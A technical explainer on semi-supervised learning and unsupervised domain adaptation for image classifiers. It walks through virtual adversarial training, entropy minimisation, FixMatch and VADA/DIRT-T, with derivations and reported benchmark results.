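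Miyato and colleagues demonstrated the intended behaviour on points in a plane, using 8 labelled points, 1,000 unlabelled ones and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. At first the network predicted different classes within the same cluster, and the penalty was very high along the boundary. After ten updates the boundary still ran through the data. The penalty remained highest for points near the boundary and brought their predictions into line with nearby labelled points, until the boundary had moved off the clusters. The researchers compare this to label propagation, an older method that passes labels from each point to its neighbours. The example is favourable because 1,000 points densely fill a small part of a plane, while no realistic number of images could fill a space of 3,072 dimensions that way.

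### Why smoothness needs confidence, and confidence needs smoothness

Grandvalet and Bengio used the unlabelled data differently. They added the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty of the output distribution, to the training objective:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\sum_k p(y=k|x)\log p(y=k|x)$$

The entropy is about 1.01 for the picture that the network scores 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other eight classes. It would be 2.30 if all ten classes were equally likely, and about 0.08 if cat had 0.99. Minimising the entropy makes the network's predictions confident on every image, whether or not they are right. Since outputs are uncertain near a decision boundary, this should push the boundary away from the data.

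Entropy minimisation alone does not guarantee that the decision boundary will run between clusters. Grandvalet and Bengio warned that the method breaks down for "wiggly functions" that change abruptly between data points, and they added a penalty on the weights to prevent this. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the failure with a small network and two crescent-shaped clusters. The network could reduce entropy just by making its scores larger, so it became extremely confident at every point while its boundary cut through both crescents, passing between individual points. Virtual adversarial training found the right boundary on the same data.

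Smoothness has the opposite weakness, since a constant output is perfectly smooth. A calculation along a line shows how the two terms correct each other. Let the line cross a boundary between two classes at a place where the density of images is ρ, and let the probability of one class rise as $1/(1+e^{-wt})$, where $t$ is the distance past the boundary and $w$ the steepness. Adding up the small-radius smoothness penalty and the entropy over the images along the line gives

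$$\text{smoothness: } \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 w\rho \qquad\qquad \text{entropy: } \frac{\pi^2\rho}{3w}$$

A network can shrink the smoothness term by making the transition gentle, and it can shrink the entropy by making the transition steep. Either escape works in the middle of a cluster. With both terms in the objective at equal weight, neither does. The cheapest steepness is then about 2.6/ε, and the total cost is about 2.6ερ. What remains is to reduce ρ by moving the boundary to where images are scarce, which is what the cluster assumption asks for. (At that steepness the small-radius formula is rough, but the exact divergence changes only the constant.)

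### Results with few labels

Miyato and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and on SVHN with 1,000, treating the rest of the training images as unlabelled. The table gives the percentage test error for their larger convolutional network. Augmentation here means small random shifts and, for CIFAR-10, horizontal flips.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, no augmentation | CIFAR-10, augmented | SVHN, no augmentation | SVHN, augmented |
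|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | 14.18 | 11.36 | 5.77 | 5.42 |
| With entropy minimisation | 13.15 | 10.55 | 4.28 | 3.86 |

Entropy minimisation removed about 7% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and more than a quarter on SVHN. With it, the method beat every earlier result that the group lists for these two datasets. Without it, virtual adversarial training was slightly behind the best rival on augmented CIFAR-10 (11.29%) and behind on SVHN. (One sentence in the paper's appendix implies augmentation in all these runs, which conflicts with the captions. The gap between the two CIFAR-10 columns suggests that the captions are right.)

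Searching for the worst direction helped far more when few images were labelled than when all were. On MNIST with 100 labelled digits, the error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with virtual adversarial ones. The search removed 80% of the errors, compared with about a quarter when every digit had a label. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and 4,000 labels, the errors were 18.56% and 14.87%. The larger benefit with few labels makes sense if the penalty has to extend the labels to the other images, which is hardly needed when every image has its own.

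It also helps to explain why the radius that worked best on CIFAR-10 was so large that the perturbed images were barely recognisable. Miyato and colleagues chose that radius because it gave the best accuracy on ordinary held-out images. For that purpose, the perturbed image has to be far enough from the original for the smoothing to influence predictions on other images, but it doesn't have to be one that the network will ever be given. Someone defending a classifier against attack would have no reason to choose such a large radius, because an attacker gains nothing by ruining the picture.

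It is hard to tell from these results how much the unlabelled images contributed, because the paper reports no network trained on the 4,000 labels alone. Oliver and colleagues made that comparison by reimplementing the main semi-supervised methods on one standard network. They tuned each method, and a baseline trained on labels alone, with 1,000 trials apiece.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
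|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| With entropy minimisation | 13.13 | 5.35 |

Training with the unlabelled images removed about a third of the errors on CIFAR-10 and more than half on SVHN, and no other method in the study did better on either dataset. But on CIFAR-10, other ways of coping with few labels did about as well. A larger, heavily regularised network reached an error rate of 13.4% with the 4,000 labels and no unlabelled images. The standard network reached 12.09% when the group trained it first on shrunken ImageNet images and then on the 4,000 labels, or 12.91% when they left out the ImageNet classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10. Pretraining on ImageNet failed for SVHN, whose images have little in common with ImageNet's.

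All such benchmarks share a weakness, because the settings are chosen using a large labelled validation set. For CIFAR-10 this set held 5,000 images, more than the labelled training set, and anyone who really had that many labels would train on them. Oliver and colleagues calculate that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labelled images. Many of the differences between methods are about one percentage point or smaller.

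### When clusters and classes disagree

Grandvalet and Bengio tested how overlap between clusters affects learning from unlabelled points. They drew two classes from Gaussian distributions in 50 dimensions and varied the overlap so that the lowest achievable error ranged from 1% to 20%. Unlabelled points helped most when the overlap was small. Averaged over 75 combinations of overlap and sample size, entropy minimisation lowered the error of a logistic classifier from 14.9% to 14.1%. With every point labelled, the error was 10.4%, so entropy minimisation closed less than a fifth of the gap.

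They also kept the two clouds and reassigned the classes so that the true boundary ran through the middle of each. A method that modelled the clouds explicitly got steadily worse as they added unlabelled points to the training set. Entropy minimisation did no harm, but only because cross-validation on the labelled points set its weight close to zero, so the unlabelled points had almost no influence.

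Real data can form clear clusters that don't match the classes to be predicted. The pair's last experiment classified 375 photographs of faces into seven expressions, with a tenth of the photographs labelled. Several photographs showed the same person, so an image's nearest neighbour was likely to show the same person with a different expression. Nearest-neighbour classification had an error of 63.1%. A classifier trained only on the labelled faces had an error of 53.6%, and entropy minimisation reduced this only to 52.0%.

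Unlabelled images may also belong to none of the classes the network is learning. This is common in practice. For example, someone who wants to recognise ten people but has few photographs of them may add a large collection of strangers' faces. Oliver and colleagues imitated this situation with CIFAR-10. They trained a network to distinguish the six animal classes, with 400 labelled images per class. They always drew the unlabelled images from four classes, but varied how many of those were animals, from all four to none, when the images showed only aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks.

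Every semi-supervised method they tested did worse as the mismatch grew, and unlabelled images from the wrong classes could leave a network less accurate than one trained on the 2,400 labels alone. The group did not retune the settings for each mix, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap. Still, one would expect some harm from the objective. Entropy minimisation pushes the network to classify a truck confidently even when every available class is an animal, and the smoothness penalty then spreads that prediction to nearby inputs.

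Later methods tried to limit the damage. *RealMix* (Nair, Fuentes Alonso and Beltramelli, 2019) reports that its method was the only one tested that still beat labelled-only training when the mismatch was large. According to *AuxMix* (2022), another method, DS3L, is theoretically guaranteed never to do worse than training on the labelled images alone. A simpler precaution is to train a classifier on the labelled images first and keep only the unlabelled images that it classifies with high confidence.

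### Expansion: the argument made exact

Real training images lie much too far apart to form a chain of neighbours in which each image falls within a small radius of the next. Earlier theory, such as Rigollet's *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-Supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, had made the cluster assumption precise. Rigollet's method estimates where the data are dense, but methods of that kind need a number of unlabelled examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, instead built the chain from the whole population of possible images.

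Call two images neighbours if the balls of radius $r$ around them overlap. For a set $V$ of images from class $i$, let $N(V)$ be all the neighbours of its members, and let $P_i$ be the probability of drawing an image from a given set when sampling from that class. The class satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if, for every $V$ with $P_i(V)\le a$,

$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

When $c$ is above 1, no small part of a class is cut off from the rest, because its neighbourhood always extends further into the class. The theory also requires the classes to be separate, meaning that at most a fraction μ of images may have an image of another class within distance $r$.

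These conditions are weaker than clustering in the everyday sense. Wei and colleagues consider bell-shaped classes in $d$ dimensions, scaled so that the typical distance between two images of the same class is around 1. These satisfy expansion with $c = 1.5$ at a radius of $1/(2\sqrt d)$, which is about 0.009 for $d = 3{,}072$. The class centres can be much closer together than two typical images of the same class, so grouping the training points by distance would fail.

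The main theorem concerns a classifier trained on pseudo-labels, which are the answers of an earlier, imperfect classifier on unlabelled images. The new classifier minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and how often its answer changes somewhere within radius $r$. If the earlier classifier errs on less than a third of each class, and small sets expand by a factor $c$ greater than 3, then

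$$\text{new error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{pseudo-label error}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

If $c = 6$, μ = 0.1% and the teacher's pseudo-labels have an error of 15% in every class, the new classifier has an error of at most 6.2%, without using any more labels.

The proof is easiest to follow when the new classifier gives all neighbours the same answer. Suppose it repeats many of the pseudo-labels' mistakes. By expansion, the images it gets wrong have a much larger neighbourhood in their own class, where the neighbours with correct pseudo-labels outnumber the repeated mistakes. The new classifier gives these neighbours the same wrong answers, so it contradicts more correct pseudo-labels than it matches wrong ones. It therefore fits the pseudo-labels worse than the true classes would, which is impossible for a classifier that minimises the objective.

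A companion theorem covers training without labels. The classifier is trained only to minimise the inconsistency, but it must predict every class often enough, which rules out a constant output. With $c = 1.5$, its error is then at most 3μ once its outputs are matched to the class names. Under these assumptions, enforcing smoothness is enough to find the clusters, so labels are needed only to name them.

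Wei and colleagues equate their inconsistency term with the consistency on adversarial examples that virtual adversarial training enforces. The two match closely but not exactly, because their term counts changes of answer, while Miyato's group penalises the KL divergence. The theorems also describe the best possible classifier, which training may not find. Nobody can check expansion directly on photographs, because it is a property of all possible images, so the team examined it on images from a generative network. By searching everything the network could produce, they found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away.

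### Why augmentation overtook adversarial perturbations

In this theory, anything that gives an image more neighbours of its own class increases $c$ and lowers the error. A small ball around the image does this poorly because it leaves out images of the same class that are far away in pixel space. For example, flipping a photograph of a cat or changing its colours moves it a long way in pixel space without changing its class.

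Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) built UDA on this idea in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*. They kept the basic scheme of virtual adversarial training, in which the prediction on the clean image is held constant as the target, but replaced the worst-case perturbation with a random augmentation. They also sharpened the target towards its most likely class and skipped images on which the network was unsure. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error depended heavily on the augmentation. Cropping and flipping gave 10.94%, Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, gave 5.43%, and RandAugment, which applies operations drawn at random from an image-processing library, gave 4.32%.

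Only the augmentation changed, so these figures are good evidence that it caused the difference. With weak augmentation, UDA was about as accurate as virtual adversarial training with entropy minimisation, which had reached 10.55% error on a different network with twice as many parameters. Xie and colleagues also compared the two methods on the same network with varying numbers of labels, and UDA was more accurate every time. They suggest this is because adversarial perturbations often contain high-frequency patterns that real images lack, while augmented images are varied and realistic.

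Their theoretical account treats images as points in a network, with a link wherever an augmentation can turn one image into another. Labels spread along the links, so each connected component needs at least one labelled image. If component $i$ has probability $P_i$, the chance that a test image falls in a component without a label, given $m$ labelled images, is

$$\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)^m$$

With 40 labels this is about 1.5% for ten equal components and 67% for a hundred. Stronger augmentation merges components, so fewer labels suffice.

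*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) simplified the method. The network classifies a weakly augmented copy of an unlabelled image, one that has only been flipped or shifted. If the top probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the network trains to predict it for a strongly augmented copy. Otherwise the image is skipped. Turning a confident prediction into a definite label serves the same purpose as entropy minimisation, so FixMatch still combines consistency with confidence and changes only the perturbation. The error on CIFAR-10 was 4.26% with 4,000 labels and 5.07% with 250. When both copies were weakly augmented, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely better than guessing.

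FixMatch can also learn from very few labels. With a single labelled image per class, Sohn and colleagues reached a median accuracy of 64% on CIFAR-10, with individual runs ranging from 49% to 85%. Accuracy depended heavily on which images were labelled. The median was 78% when they were highly typical examples, and training failed completely when they were outliers.

Augmentation performs better partly because it uses knowledge that the adversarial search does not. Someone has to know that a mirrored cat is still a cat but a mirrored digit may not be a digit, so Sohn and colleagues left out flips on SVHN. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues similarly described the augmentations in competing methods as a strong assumption about the unlabelled images. Virtual adversarial training needs only a gradient and a sensible measure of distance, and Sohn and colleagues list adversarial perturbations among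 the substitutes for strong augmentation that do not depend on the type of data. This is still a reason to use the method on data with no obvious equivalent of flipping a photograph, as in the 2026 work on time series and radio signals.

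## Adapting to a new image domain: VADA and DIRT-T

So far the unlabelled images have come from the same collection as the labelled ones. In unsupervised domain adaptation, they come from a different domain. A domain is a distribution of images together with the rule that assigns their classes. The labelled images come from a source domain, such as MNIST digits, and the unlabelled ones come from a related target domain, such as photographs of house numbers. The aim is a classifier with a low target error, which is the share of target images it gets wrong.

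People adapt classifiers to new domains because labels can be much easier to get in one domain than in another. Wilson and Cook (2018) report in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* that labelling every object in one photograph from Cityscapes, a dataset of real street scenes, took about an hour and a half. Labelling a synthetic street scene takes far less time. But a classifier trained only on the source can do badly on the target. In *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) trained a network on MNIST and found that it classified only 40.9% of SVHN digits correctly. Training on SVHN's varied photographs and testing on MNIST's plain digits gave an accuracy of 82.4%.

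### A bound on the target error

How well can a classifier do in a domain where it has seen no labels? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave an answer for two classes that most later work starts from. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and let $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ and $\mathrm{err}_T(h)$ be the error of a classifier $h$ on the source and on the target. Then

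$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + J$$

Here $J$ is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how differently two classifiers can relate to each other in the two domains:

$$d(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|P_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - P_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\big|$$

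It is large if some pair of classifiers agrees on nearly all source images but disagrees on many target images. Source labels are then not enough to choose between the two for the target images.

The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error.

1. Wherever $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\mathrm{err}_T(h)$ is at most $\mathrm{err}_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
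2. By the definition of $d(S,T)$, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$.
3. On the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most $\mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathrm{err}_S(h^*)$.

Adding these up gives the bound, with $J = \mathrm{err}_S(h^*) + \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)$.

We can estimate the source error from labelled source images and the divergence from unlabelled images. Ben-David and colleagues showed that a closely related divergence can be estimated by training a classifier to distinguish source images from target images. If its error rate is $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Greyscale handwriting and colour photographs are easy to distinguish, so for MNIST and SVHN the estimate would be close to 2. The bound includes half the divergence,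 or about 1 here, so it is no help because it allows an error of about 100%.

Nobody can measure $J$ without target labels. Shu and colleagues distinguish two cases by it, with terms adapted from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In conservative adaptation, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well in both domains. In non-conservative adaptation, the classifier with the lowest joint error is not the best one for the target:

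$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{err}_T(h) < \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)$$

Their abstract describes the non-conservative case more strongly, as one in which no single classifier does well in both domains. DIRT-T relies only on the inequality, which is a much weaker condition. It holds, for example, if $h^*$ has a target error of 1% and another classifier has 0.5%. Whenever it holds, requiring good performance in the source means giving up some accuracy in the target.

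### Matching features, and how it can scramble the classes

The divergence between two sets of images is fixed, but training can change the features a network computes from them. The network consists of a feature extractor $f$, which turns an image into a list of hidden values, and a small classifier that takes those values as input. If the features of source and target images have the same distribution, no classifier can use them to tell the domains apart, and the divergence measured on the features is zero.

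Domain adversarial training pursues this with a second network, the discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a feature list came from the source. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* introduced the method in 2014, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended it. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_s(\theta) + \lambda_d\,\max_D\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{S}\log D(f(x)) + \mathbb{E}_{T}\log\big(1-D(f(x))\big)\Big\}$$

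where $\ell_s$ is the cross-entropy on the labelled source images. The maximum in braces is 0 if the discriminator can separate the domains perfectly. If the features match exactly, the best it can do is to answer ½ every time, and the maximum falls to $-2\log 2 \approx -1.39$. "Adversarial" here refers to this opposing network and has nothing to do with perturbed images.

A gradient reversal layer between the two networks simplifies training by letting one backward pass train both. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back, so the discriminator improves while the feature extractor is pushed to make the discriminator's task harder. Shu and colleagues instead updated the two networks in turn, which they found more stable in some early experiments.

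Matching the features lowers the first two terms of the bound, but it can raise the joint error. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. The source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. The target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 belong to class 1. All other points belong to class 0. A classifier that assigns class 1 to points between −½ and 3/2, and class 0 to the rest, labels every point correctly, so the joint error is zero.

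The feature extractor could shift the source points up by 1 and the target points down by 1. Both sets would then lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the features would match perfectly. But class 1 would be the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so a classifier's answer at any given point would be right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its source and target errors would always add up to 100%, so reducing the source error would increase the target error. If the extractor also flipped the target points, the classes would line up, but the features would match equally well, so the discriminator could not distinguish this arrangement from the first.

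Shu and colleagues had already described a similar failure, in any number of dimensions. If no image belongs to both domains and the feature extractor can represent every function, it can treat target images separately from source images. With two equally common classes, it can give target cats the features of source dogs and target dogs the features of source cats. The classifier then labels every source image correctly and every target image incorrectly, even though the features match. They also prove that restricting $\mathcal{H}$ to classifiers with matched features leaves the divergence in the bound at its maximum of 2. Real networks can't represent every function, and Shu and colleagues suspect that this limit, together with gradient-based training, explains why domain adversarial training often works anyway.

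Matching also fails when the classes occur at different rates in the two domains. Suppose half the source images are cats, but 90% of the target images are. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts "cat" for half of the source images and, if the features match, for half of the target images too. It therefore misclassifies at least 40% of the target images. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a lower bound of this kind for every algorithm that learns matched features.

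No method can avoid such problems using only source labels and unlabelled target images. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which adaptation is impossible unless the domains overlap or one makes a further assumption. Shu and colleagues make the cluster assumption.

### The VADA objective

Virtual adversarial domain adaptation (VADA) adds the smoothness penalty and the conditional entropy to domain adversarial training:

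$$\min_\theta\; \ell_s(\theta) + \lambda_d\,A(\theta) + \lambda_s V_s(\theta) + \lambda_t\big[V_t(\theta) + C_t(\theta)\big]$$

- $\ell_s$ is the cross-entropy on labelled source images, and the only term that uses labels. (The printed definition lacks its minus sign.)
- $A$ is the discriminator's term, the maximum in braces above.
- $V_s$ and $V_t$ are the average smoothness penalties on source and target images, with the worst perturbation found as in virtual adversarial training.
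- $C_t$ is the average entropy of the predictions on target images.

The two terms in square brackets measure how badly the classifier violates the cluster assumption in the target domain. They are needed because matching features across domains doesn't determine which target images go with which class. If a cluster of target images is split between two classes, the decision boundary must pass through the cluster, and these terms penalize that. But they don't prevent whole clusters from being assigned to the wrong class.

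Minimising the entropy requires the smoothness penalty as well, because training can measure the entropy only at the target images it has. Suppose that, in a problem with two classes, two target images from the same cluster are 0.2 apart and the decision boundary runs halfway between them. Each class has a probability of 0.5 at the boundary. If the local Lipschitz constant is 1, the probability can change by at most 0.1 between the boundary and either image, so neither class can have a probability above 0.6 at either image. The entropy at both images is then at least 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, and minimising it will push the boundary away. Without a limit on the slope, the probability can jump from 0.0001 to 0.9999 between the two images, which gives a measured entropy of about 0.001 even though the boundary still splits the cluster.

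The bracketed terms shrink $\mathcal{H}$ by ruling out some classifiers, which leaves fewer pairs that agree on the source and disagree on the target. Shu and colleagues argue that VADA tightens the bound in this way. This does reduce the divergence, but $J$ is a minimum over the same set, so it rises if the best joint classifier is among those excluded. Whether the bound improves overall depends on whether the classes form clusters.

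For MNIST to SVHN, the group used the weights $\lambda_d = 0.01$, $\lambda_s = 1$ and $\lambda_t = 0.01$. But for both tasks between CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another dataset of everyday objects, the best setting for $\lambda_d$ was zero, which removes the discriminator. From STL-10 to CIFAR-10, $\lambda_s$ was zero too. This leaves the cross-entropy on labelled images plus smoothness and entropy on unlabelled ones, which is the same semi-supervised objective as in the previous section, except that the two sets of images come from different datasets.

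### DIRT-T: letting go of the source

VADA still has to classify source images correctly. In the non-conservative case this holds the classifier back, so Shu and colleagues added another phase of training, decision-boundary iterative refinement training with a teacher (DIRT-T). It starts from the VADA classifier, discards the source images and the discriminator, and lowers only the target loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = V_t(\theta) + C_t(\theta)$$

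Minimising the target loss on its own is dangerous. A classifier that labels every image "3" with complete confidence has no entropy and is perfectly smooth, so its target loss is zero. The loss is also zero for a classifier that finds every cluster but gives each one the wrong label. Without the source labels, the only information about which label belongs to which cluster is in the classifier's starting weights, so training must not move far from them.

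Ordinary gradient descent limits the length of each step in the weights. That is a poor limit here, because the same length can mean a tiny change to the classifier or a large one, depending on how the weights encode it. Shu and colleagues instead limit the change in the classifier's outputs. A step $\Delta$ should solve

$$\min_\Delta\; \mathcal{L}_t(\theta+\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{T}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y|x,\theta)\,\|\,p(y|x,\theta+\Delta)\big] \le \kappa$$

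for some small κ. The standard way to handle a constraint is to move it into the objective with a multiplier (the Lagrangian). The constant κ then drops out, since it does not depend on $\Delta$. Writing $\theta_{n-1}$ for the old weights and $\theta_n$ for the new ones, and rescaling, gives the objective of DIRT-T:

$$\min_{\theta_n}\; \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_n) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y|x,\theta_{n-1})\,\|\,p(y|x,\theta_n)\big]$$

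The old classifier is the teacher, the new one is the student, and the last term is the teacher term. (This β is the weight of the teacher term and has no connection with the β of TRADES.)

For small steps this amounts to the natural gradient, a form of gradient descent that measures distance by the change in a model's outputs. The divergence is then approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where

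$$F = \mathbb{E}_{T}\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla_\theta\log p_k)(\nabla_\theta\log p_k)^\top$$

Replace the target loss by its linear approximation, set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero, and the best step (if $F$ is invertible) is

$$\Delta = -\frac{\lambda_t}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_t$$

The inverse of $F$ shortens the step in directions where the outputs are sensitive to the weights and lengthens it in other directions. $F$ has a row and a column for every weight in the network, so it is too large to invert in practice. Shu and colleagues instead hold the teacher fixed, take 5,000 ordinary gradient steps on the combined objective (500 for the simplest target domains), then make the student the new teacher and repeat. The student can move far from the teacher in 5,000 steps, so "natural gradient" describes the idea better than the procedure.

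DIRT-T therefore contains two KL divergences that are easy to confuse:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y|x,\theta)\,\|\,p(y|x+r,\theta)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y|x,\theta_{n-1})\,\|\,p(y|x,\theta_n)\big]$$

The smoothness penalty, on the left, compares two images under the same weights, using an inner search to find the worst perturbation $r$. The teacher term, on the right, compares two sets of weights on the same image, without a search. A constant classifier has a smoothness penalty of zero, but moving from the VADA classifier to a constant one would make the teacher term very large. To second order, both terms are quadratic forms in a Fisher information matrix, with derivatives taken with respect to the image for the smoothness penalty and the weights for the teacher term.

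The teacher term also trains the student on pseudo-labels, since it equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy of the student's predictions against the teacher's probabilities for the target images. DIRT-T therefore balances agreement with these imperfect labels against consistency around each image, much like the objective in the expansion theory that Wei and colleagues published two years later. Shu and colleagues similarly interpret the pseudo-labeled target images as a new source domain. The source and target images are then identical, so there are no features left to match.

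### What each part contributed

Shu and colleagues tested the methods on seven image tasks. MNIST-M contains MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of target test images classified correctly. "Features only" is their own version of domain adversarial training.

| Source → target | Source only | Features only | VADA without smoothness penalty | VADA | DIRT-T |
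|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.9 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 94.5 | 99.4 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9 | 60.6 | 66.8 | 73.3 | 76.5 |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 88.6 | 90.1 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 86.2 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.3 | – |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

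In all these runs the network first applied instance normalisation, which rescales each colour channel of each image to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes differences in brightness and contrast, and on MNIST to SVHN, the hardest task, it mattered as much as any part of the objective. Without it, accuracy on that task was 27.9% for source-only training, 47.5% for VADA and 54.5% for DIRT-T. VADA ran without the entropy term there, because minimising entropy soon led to a degenerate solution. Between STL-10 and CIFAR-10, VADA and DIRT-T did about two points better without the normalisation.

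Matching features did harm in one case, SVHN to MNIST, where it lowered accuracy by 14 points compared with no adaptation. Adding the entropy term more than made up for the drop, and the smoothness penalty added another 11 points. The penalty improved VADA on six of the seven tasks, by 0.8 to 11.4 points. The exception was CIFAR-10 to STL-10, where VADA did slightly better without it.

The timing of the penalty also matters. On MNIST to SVHN, leaving it out of both phases gave a final accuracy of 68.6%. Restoring it for DIRT-T alone raised that only to 69.8%, compared with 76.5% when both phases had it. This makes sense if DIRT-T mostly refines the clusters that VADA produces. It can move a boundary out of a cluster, but the teacher term discourages relabeling a whole cluster. On SVHN to MNIST, where the target clusters are well separated, restoring the penalty for DIRT-T alone was enough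 to reach 99.4%.

The group also tested whether matched features and a low source error are enough for good accuracy on the target. They usually applied the discriminator to the features that enter the last three convolutional layers. On MNIST to SVHN, domain adversarial training with the discriminator there gave 99.3% accuracy on the source and 57.9% on the target. When they moved the discriminator one convolution deeper, the features matched far better, and the group's lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, fell from 0.235 to 0.012. Source accuracy was still 97.0%, but target accuracy dropped to 40.0%, about what the network achieves with no adaptation. The extra layer had probably given the network more freedom to match the domains in the wrong way.

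With VADA, the same change lowered target accuracy by less, from 73.3% to 61.5%. Shu and colleagues suggest that once the classifier is smooth, matched features and low source error correlate more strongly with good adaptation. The evidence for this is thin, since better matching still came with worse accuracy.

Removing the teacher term made accuracy collapse, as expected. From SVHN to MNIST, plain gradient descent on the target loss improved accuracy at first. Then the divergence between the classifier and its predecessor sometimes jumped, and accuracy dropped sharply each time. From STL-10 to CIFAR-10, where the clusters are much less distinct, accuracy fell from the start.

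### Where the method stops working

DIRT-T needs enough target images to show where the clusters are. "A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation" does not apply it when adapting from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, because the STL-10 training set is so small that entropy estimates were unreliable.

DIRT-T also made no difference on the one task without images, recognising activities such as walking or falling from their effect on a Wi-Fi signal. The source data came from one room and the target data from another. Accuracy was 35.7% for source-only training, 38.0% for domain adversarial training, and 53.0% for both VADA and DIRT-T. Shu and colleagues explain that VADA had already separated the target data into clear clusters, which left DIRT-T nothing to improve. Since 47% of the answers were still wrong, many clusters probably had the wrong class, which the target loss does not penalise.

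The refinement can also be unstable. On MNIST to SVHN, replacing the teacher more often occasionally gave accuracies as high as 87%, more than ten percentage points above the reported figure. The main comparison omits these results because they varied so much between runs. A practitioner with no target labels could not tell which runs were good.

For each task, the group used 1,000 labelled target images to choose the weights of the terms and the length of VADA training, but did not train on those labels. The search was small, with two candidate values for each of three weights, and the group recommends a default setting for anyone without labels. Training on 1,000 labels can give much higher accuracy, however. Virtual adversarial training with entropy minimisation had reached 95.7% on SVHN using 1,000 labelled SVHN images and the rest unlabelled, against 76.5% for DIRT-T starting from MNIST.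 The networks differ, and Miyato's group also chose its settings on held-out labels, but neither is likely to explain a gap of 19 points. Adaptation is more attractive when the source resembles the target, and DIRT-T reached 96.2% on SVHN when it started from synthetic digits.

*Unsupervised Domain Adversarial Self-Calibration for Electromyography-based Gesture Recognition* (Côté-Allard, Gagnon-Turcotte and colleagues, 2019) provides an outside test of VADA and DIRT-T. An armband that measures muscle activity can be used to recognise hand gestures, but its signal drifts over days and shifts each time the wearer puts it back on. The group recorded 20 people in three sessions over two weeks and adapted a classifier from the first session to the later ones without new labels. They compared domain adversarial training, VADA and DIRT-T with their own method, which had the highest average accuracy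 in every case tested. Their method corrects pseudo-labels using neighbouring moments, since a person usually holds a gesture for longer than one 150-millisecond window. As with image augmentation, knowledge of the specific kind of data helped more than a general assumption about clusters.

### Adapting without the source data

DIRT-T discards the source images only after VADA has trained on them alongside the target images. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, removed the need for source images during adaptation. Their method, SHOT, starts from a classifier that someone else has trained on the source and adapts it without using the source images, which might be private hospital records. They cite DIRT-T as evidence that a feature extractor tuned to the target alone can beat one shared by both domains.

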